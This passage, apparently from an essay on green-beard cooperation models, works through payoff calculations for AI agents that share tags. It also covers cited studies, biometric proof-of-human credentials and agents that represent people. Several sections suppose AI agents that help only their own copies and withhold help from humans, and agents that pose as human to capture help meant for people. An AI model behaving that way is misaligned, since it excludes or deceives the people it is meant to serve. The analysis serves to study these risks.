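Tags can also reduce cooperation that would have existed without them. *Evil green beards* (García, Traulsen and van Veelen, 2014) modelled populations with both tags and assortment. When assortment was low, the population alternated between periods when agents helped others with the same tag and periods when they refused to help, as in other tag models. When assortment was high enough to support helping everyone, agents used tags to withhold help from those without the same tag.

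A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone has a red tag and helps everyone else, and 40 per cent of any individual's meetings are with its own type, while the rest are random. With b = 3 and c = 1, the helpers average 2. Three newcomers would do as follows while they were rare:

| Newcomer | Average payoff | Can it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Red, refuses everyone | 1.8 | No |
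| Blue, refuses everyone | 1.8 | No |
| Blue, helps only blue | 2.6 | Yes |

Newcomers that refuse everyone lose too much when they meet one another. Blue newcomers that help only others with their own tag avoid this loss and still receive help from the red majority.

This matters for humans because most AI agents now help whoever uses them, regardless of what the user is. An agent that often dealt with its own copies could gain by continuing to help them and no longer helping anyone else. The people it stopped helping would lose a payoff of 3 at each meeting compared with a world in which agents helped everyone, but a green-beard model that starts with no helping would show no loss.

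#### Agents that help only the other group

Some models of this kind predict the opposite of in-group favouritism. *Green-beard effect predicts the evolution of traitorousness in the two-tag Prisoner's dilemma* (Laird, 2011) presents a spatial model with only two tags. When helpers lost little relative to what recipients gained, agents that helped only the other group took over the population. When the ratio of loss to gain was intermediate, these agents coexisted with agents that helped their own group and agents that helped nobody, in a cycle like rock-paper-scissors.

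Agents that help only the other group do well in clusters where the two groups are mixed. If two tags were arranged like the colours on a chessboard, each of these agents would exchange help with all four neighbours, since squares that share an edge differ in colour. In Laird's model, the mixture became too diluted with more than two tags, and the strategy failed.

Laird's two-tag result is a poor basis for optimism about humans and AI. Applying it would require AI agents to help humans but not one another, and humans to help AI agents but not one another. It also relies on stable neighbours. Flaig and Houy cite a proof that, in a well-mixed population, agents that help only the other group cannot persist alongside agents that help nobody. Laird's result is more useful as a warning about how sensitive these models are, since going from two tags to three can change which group receives help.

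### From simulated outsiders to humans

Unlike simulated non-bearers, humans can help one another without the mark, they own and deploy the agents, and they can deal with the same agent many times. These differences affect the predictions.

#### Cooperation without the mark

Now suppose the humans in the electricity example also help one another, with the same benefits and costs as the agents. When each group is half the population, both average 11 and the humans keep their 50 per cent share. If agents are 90 per cent of the population and everyone meets at random, agents gain 1.8 from helping and humans gain only 0.2, because they seldom meet other humans.

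People do not have to meet at random, however. If humans dealt only with one another, each would gain 2 no matter how common the agents became. They would not need a cryptographic mark, because they can use reputations, contracts and courts to expose or punish cheats. But they would give up whatever they could have gained from trading with agents.

#### People who own agents

A simulated agent keeps its payoff and uses it to reproduce, but an AI agent's earnings normally go to its principal. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out that models of mixed populations typically treat artificial agents as independent, although companies may own them or interest groups may direct them. They suggest multilevel models in which both agents and organisations interact.

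In the electricity example, who loses depends on who owns the agents. Suppose the 50 agents belong to 50 people, and another 50 people have no agents. The agents' extra earnings go to their owners, so the people without agents fall behind the owners. If one company owns all 50 agents, it gets 52.4 per cent of the electricity.

If all 100 people have an agent, everyone averages 12, but the supply is fixed, so everyone gets 10 units again. Each person then needs an agent just to keep up. They would all benefit only if the agents' help to one another also increased the supply or produced something else people wanted.

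As long as principals control their agents, the models are a better guide to inequality between people than to conflict between humans and AI. They would apply more directly to humans as a group if agents kept their own earnings and paid for their own copies.

#### Repeated dealings

Most green-beard models concern partners that may never meet again. But a person and an agent that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate by returning favours, without needing to know how the other makes decisions.

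Suppose at each exchange an agent gives up 1 to help a person, who gives back h. After each exchange, they deal with each other again with probability w, and if either cheats, the other never helps again. An agent that keeps helping expects a total of (h − 1)/(1 − w), while one that cheats at the first exchange gets h once. Helping is therefore better if w is greater than 1/h.

| What the person gives back, h | Chance of another exchange needed, w |
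|---|---|
| 3 | more than 33% |
| 1.5 | more than 67% |
| 1.1 | more than 91% |
| 1 or less | no chance is high enough |

Hendrycks argues that this kind of cooperation will last only while humans have something to offer. An AI far more capable than any person would gain little by working with people. He notes that humans cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, because we do not have strong reciprocal relationships with them. AIs could still benefit one another, so reciprocity might develop among them and leave humans out.

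In terms of the table, Hendrycks expects h to fall below 1. This is plausible for human labour, but people can also trade what they own. Someone who owns a data centre or a power station has something to offer even if every agent is better than that person at every task. The argument is stronger if agents can ignore property rights and take the electricity instead of paying for it.

A person can have an ordinary digital signature, which is enough for an agent to return favours because it only has to recognise the person it dealt with last time.

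#### AI systems that help everyone

Several models suggest that AI agents could make humans more cooperative with one another. Han and colleagues review evidence that a small fraction of very simple agents can be enough. In one experiment, a few bots that behaved randomly improved coordination among people in a network. In repeated dilemmas, a few players with a fixed policy of cooperating stabilised cooperation among people who might otherwise have stopped. In theoretical models, a small share of agents that always cooperate can also do this, depending on how strongly people respond to differences in payoff.

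*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of AI in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with humans. Samaritan AIs help everyone, while discriminatory AIs help only those who cooperate. The Samaritans could produce more cooperation among the humans, even though they also help people who cheat. According to the published version, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), discriminatory AIs produced more cooperation only in fast-moving societies, where people are quick to copy whoever has the higher payoff. When people could tell humans from AIs, they cooperated more if they ignored the AIs' payoffs.

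Unlike a Samaritan or a discriminatory AI in this sense, a green-beard agent would refuse to help people no matter how they behaved. It would therefore give them no reason to cooperate, whereas a discriminatory AI lets them earn its help.

In these models, humans and AIs do not compete for the same resources, and the AIs follow fixed rules that selection cannot change. The models are therefore evidence of what AI agents could do for people if someone built them to, but not evidence that selection would produce such agents.

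### Representation by a signed agent

A person who cannot carry the mark could send an agent that does. Companies already sell parts of this arrangement. Jadhav (2026), in *Proof, Enigma link KYB to authorized people, AI agents with biometrics*, reports that Proof and Enigma have launched credentials for "know your business" checks, which establish who is behind a company. The credentials use biometrics to identify an authorised person and can extend that person's authorisation to an AI agent. Burt (2026), in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*, describes Token's fingerprint authentication for AI agents.

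These products can show who authorised an agent, but not that it follows a helping rule. To show that, the agent would need something like the public wrapper described earlier. Other bearers would then help it, and the person it represented would benefit.

#### What representation would be worth

With b = 3 and c = 1, a person whose agent carried the mark and met others at random would gain 2p per meeting, where p is the share of bearers in the population. If running the agent cost 0.5 per meeting, it would be worthwhile only once bearers made up more than a quarter of the population. The first people to use such agents would therefore lose money unless they began within a group that dealt mainly with one another.

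The pressure to get an agent would grow as more people got one. A person without an agent would miss a net gain of 0.5 per meeting when half the population were bearers and 1.3 when nine-tenths were. People who could not afford an agent, or were not allowed one, would fall furthest behind when almost everyone else had one.

Individual outcomes also vary around the average. Suppose a specialist's agent helps others ten times a day but needs help only twice. The specialist gains 6 and gives up 10, a net loss of 4. Someone whose agent needs help ten times and gives it twice has a net gain of 28. The specialist would do better to leave the scheme and charge for advice.

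#### Giving up control

The mark would be useful to other agents only if the principal could not tell its own agent to stop helping them. The principal would therefore have to accept that the agent would sometimes act against the principal's immediate interests. A seller's agent, for example, might have to help a buyer's agent with the same mark.

Many people would prefer an agent that took help and gave none, so once humans have signed agents, some of them become a source of falsebeards as well as possible victims of exclusion. A mark that is better at preventing falsebeards leaves each person with less control over their own agent.

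A person could limit the loss of control by choosing a narrow rule. For example, an agent might share spare computing time with other bearers but never reveal information about its principal. This would also make the scheme less valuable to others.

Representation by an agent also does not cover the dealings people handle themselves. If an agent treats other bearers well because of their marks, it has no reason to do the same for the people those bearers represent when they contact it directly. A landlord's agent might answer a tenant's agent promptly but ignore the tenant's own letters.

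### "Human" as a favoured mark

People might also carry a mark of their own. In October 2026, World, a company that uses biometrics to confirm that someone is a person, launched tools for banks. Singal reports that the tools combine cryptographic credentials with checks on AI agents and with liveness checks, which test whether a real person is present (*World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026). Developers could build AI agents to favour anyone with such a credential.

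This kind of credential could make existing fair treatment of humans more reliable, because the agents Wang and colleagues tested could go back to favouring other AIs when they were unsure whether outsiders were human.

But the same credential would make humans easier to exclude. An agent that harmed only outsiders would first have to recognise them. If most agents carried signatures, humans would already be fairly easy to identify by their lack of one, but proof of humanity would remove the remaining doubt.

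#### Who would pay for the favour?

A rule of helping humans is not a green beard, because the humans being helped do not carry a copy of the rule. An agent that gives up one unit of payoff to help a person makes its rule less likely to spread, unless humans do something in return, such as buying or copying the agents that help them. As in Lo and Zhao's model, this helps the rule spread only if people can tell which agents to reward.

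Alternatively, agents could sustain the rule among themselves. Suppose a mark certifies that its bearers help both humans and other bearers. Let a fifth of an agent's meetings be with humans and the rest with other agents, half of which are bearers. With b = 3 and c = 1, each bearer gains an average of 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8 per meeting from other bearers and loses 0.2 by helping humans. Its net payoff is 0.6, compared with 0 for agents without the mark. Bearers would do better than other agents as long as they made up more than an eighth of all agents.

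In this scheme, agents gain more from one another's help than they lose by helping humans. An agent that refused to help humans would save the 0.2 but lose the 0.8, because it would fail the check and the other agents would stop helping it.

A rival mark whose bearers helped one another but ignored humans could still outperform the human-friendly mark, because its bearers would not have to give up the 0.2. While they were rare, they would seldom meet and would average close to 0, so the human-friendly mark would keep its lead. The rival would do better once its share of agents came within 12.5 percentage points of the human-friendly mark's share.

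The human-friendly mark would therefore benefit greatly from being established first. A law or an industry standard could also protect it by keeping rival marks from reaching that level. As with any mark for AI agents, though, the signature would have to be tied to how an agent behaves.

#### Impostors

If a "human" tag attracted help, AI agents would gain by passing as human. These impostors would take help meant for humans and weaken the reason to give it. They would not quite be falsebeards, because real humans with the tag need not help anyone either.

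Suppose an agent gives up 1 for each partner it helps, and people's support is worth 1.5 to it for each real human it helps. If a share s of the partners marked as human are impostors, helping is worthwhile only if 1.5(1 − s) > 1, so impostors must make up less than a third of those partners. If human support were worth 3, the limit would be two-thirds.

Liveness checks make it harder to use a stolen credential, but they would not stop a person from deliberately lending one. Someone could scan their fingerprint and then let an AI agent take over. Requiring a new check for every request would slow this down, but it would also annoy honest users.

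A limit on how much help each person can receive could be more effective. Suppose each act of help is worth 3, a person normally needs two acts a day, and the limit is 20 a day. An impostor could get 60 a day from a borrowed credential, while its owner would give up only 6 by lending it, so they could easily agree on a price. If the limit were two a day, the credential would be worth 6 to either of them, and the owner would have little reason to lend it. A limit this low works only if nobody can get a second credential, and it would leave people with unusual needs short of help.

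Agents authorized by a person's signature make it harder to decide who should receive the help meant for humans. If these agents qualified, any operator could get the help by finding one person willing to sign. If they did not, people would have to appear in person to be treated as human, and would lose most of the time an agent was supposed to save them. A possible compromise is for a person and all their agents to share one limit on help, so that sending more agents would not bring more of it.

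Some people would have no credential because they refused to give a company their biometric data or had no access to a scanner. Agents that favoured only verified humans would treat these people like unmarked software. An agent that accepted unverified claims to be human would avoid this, but it would also help every impostor that made one.
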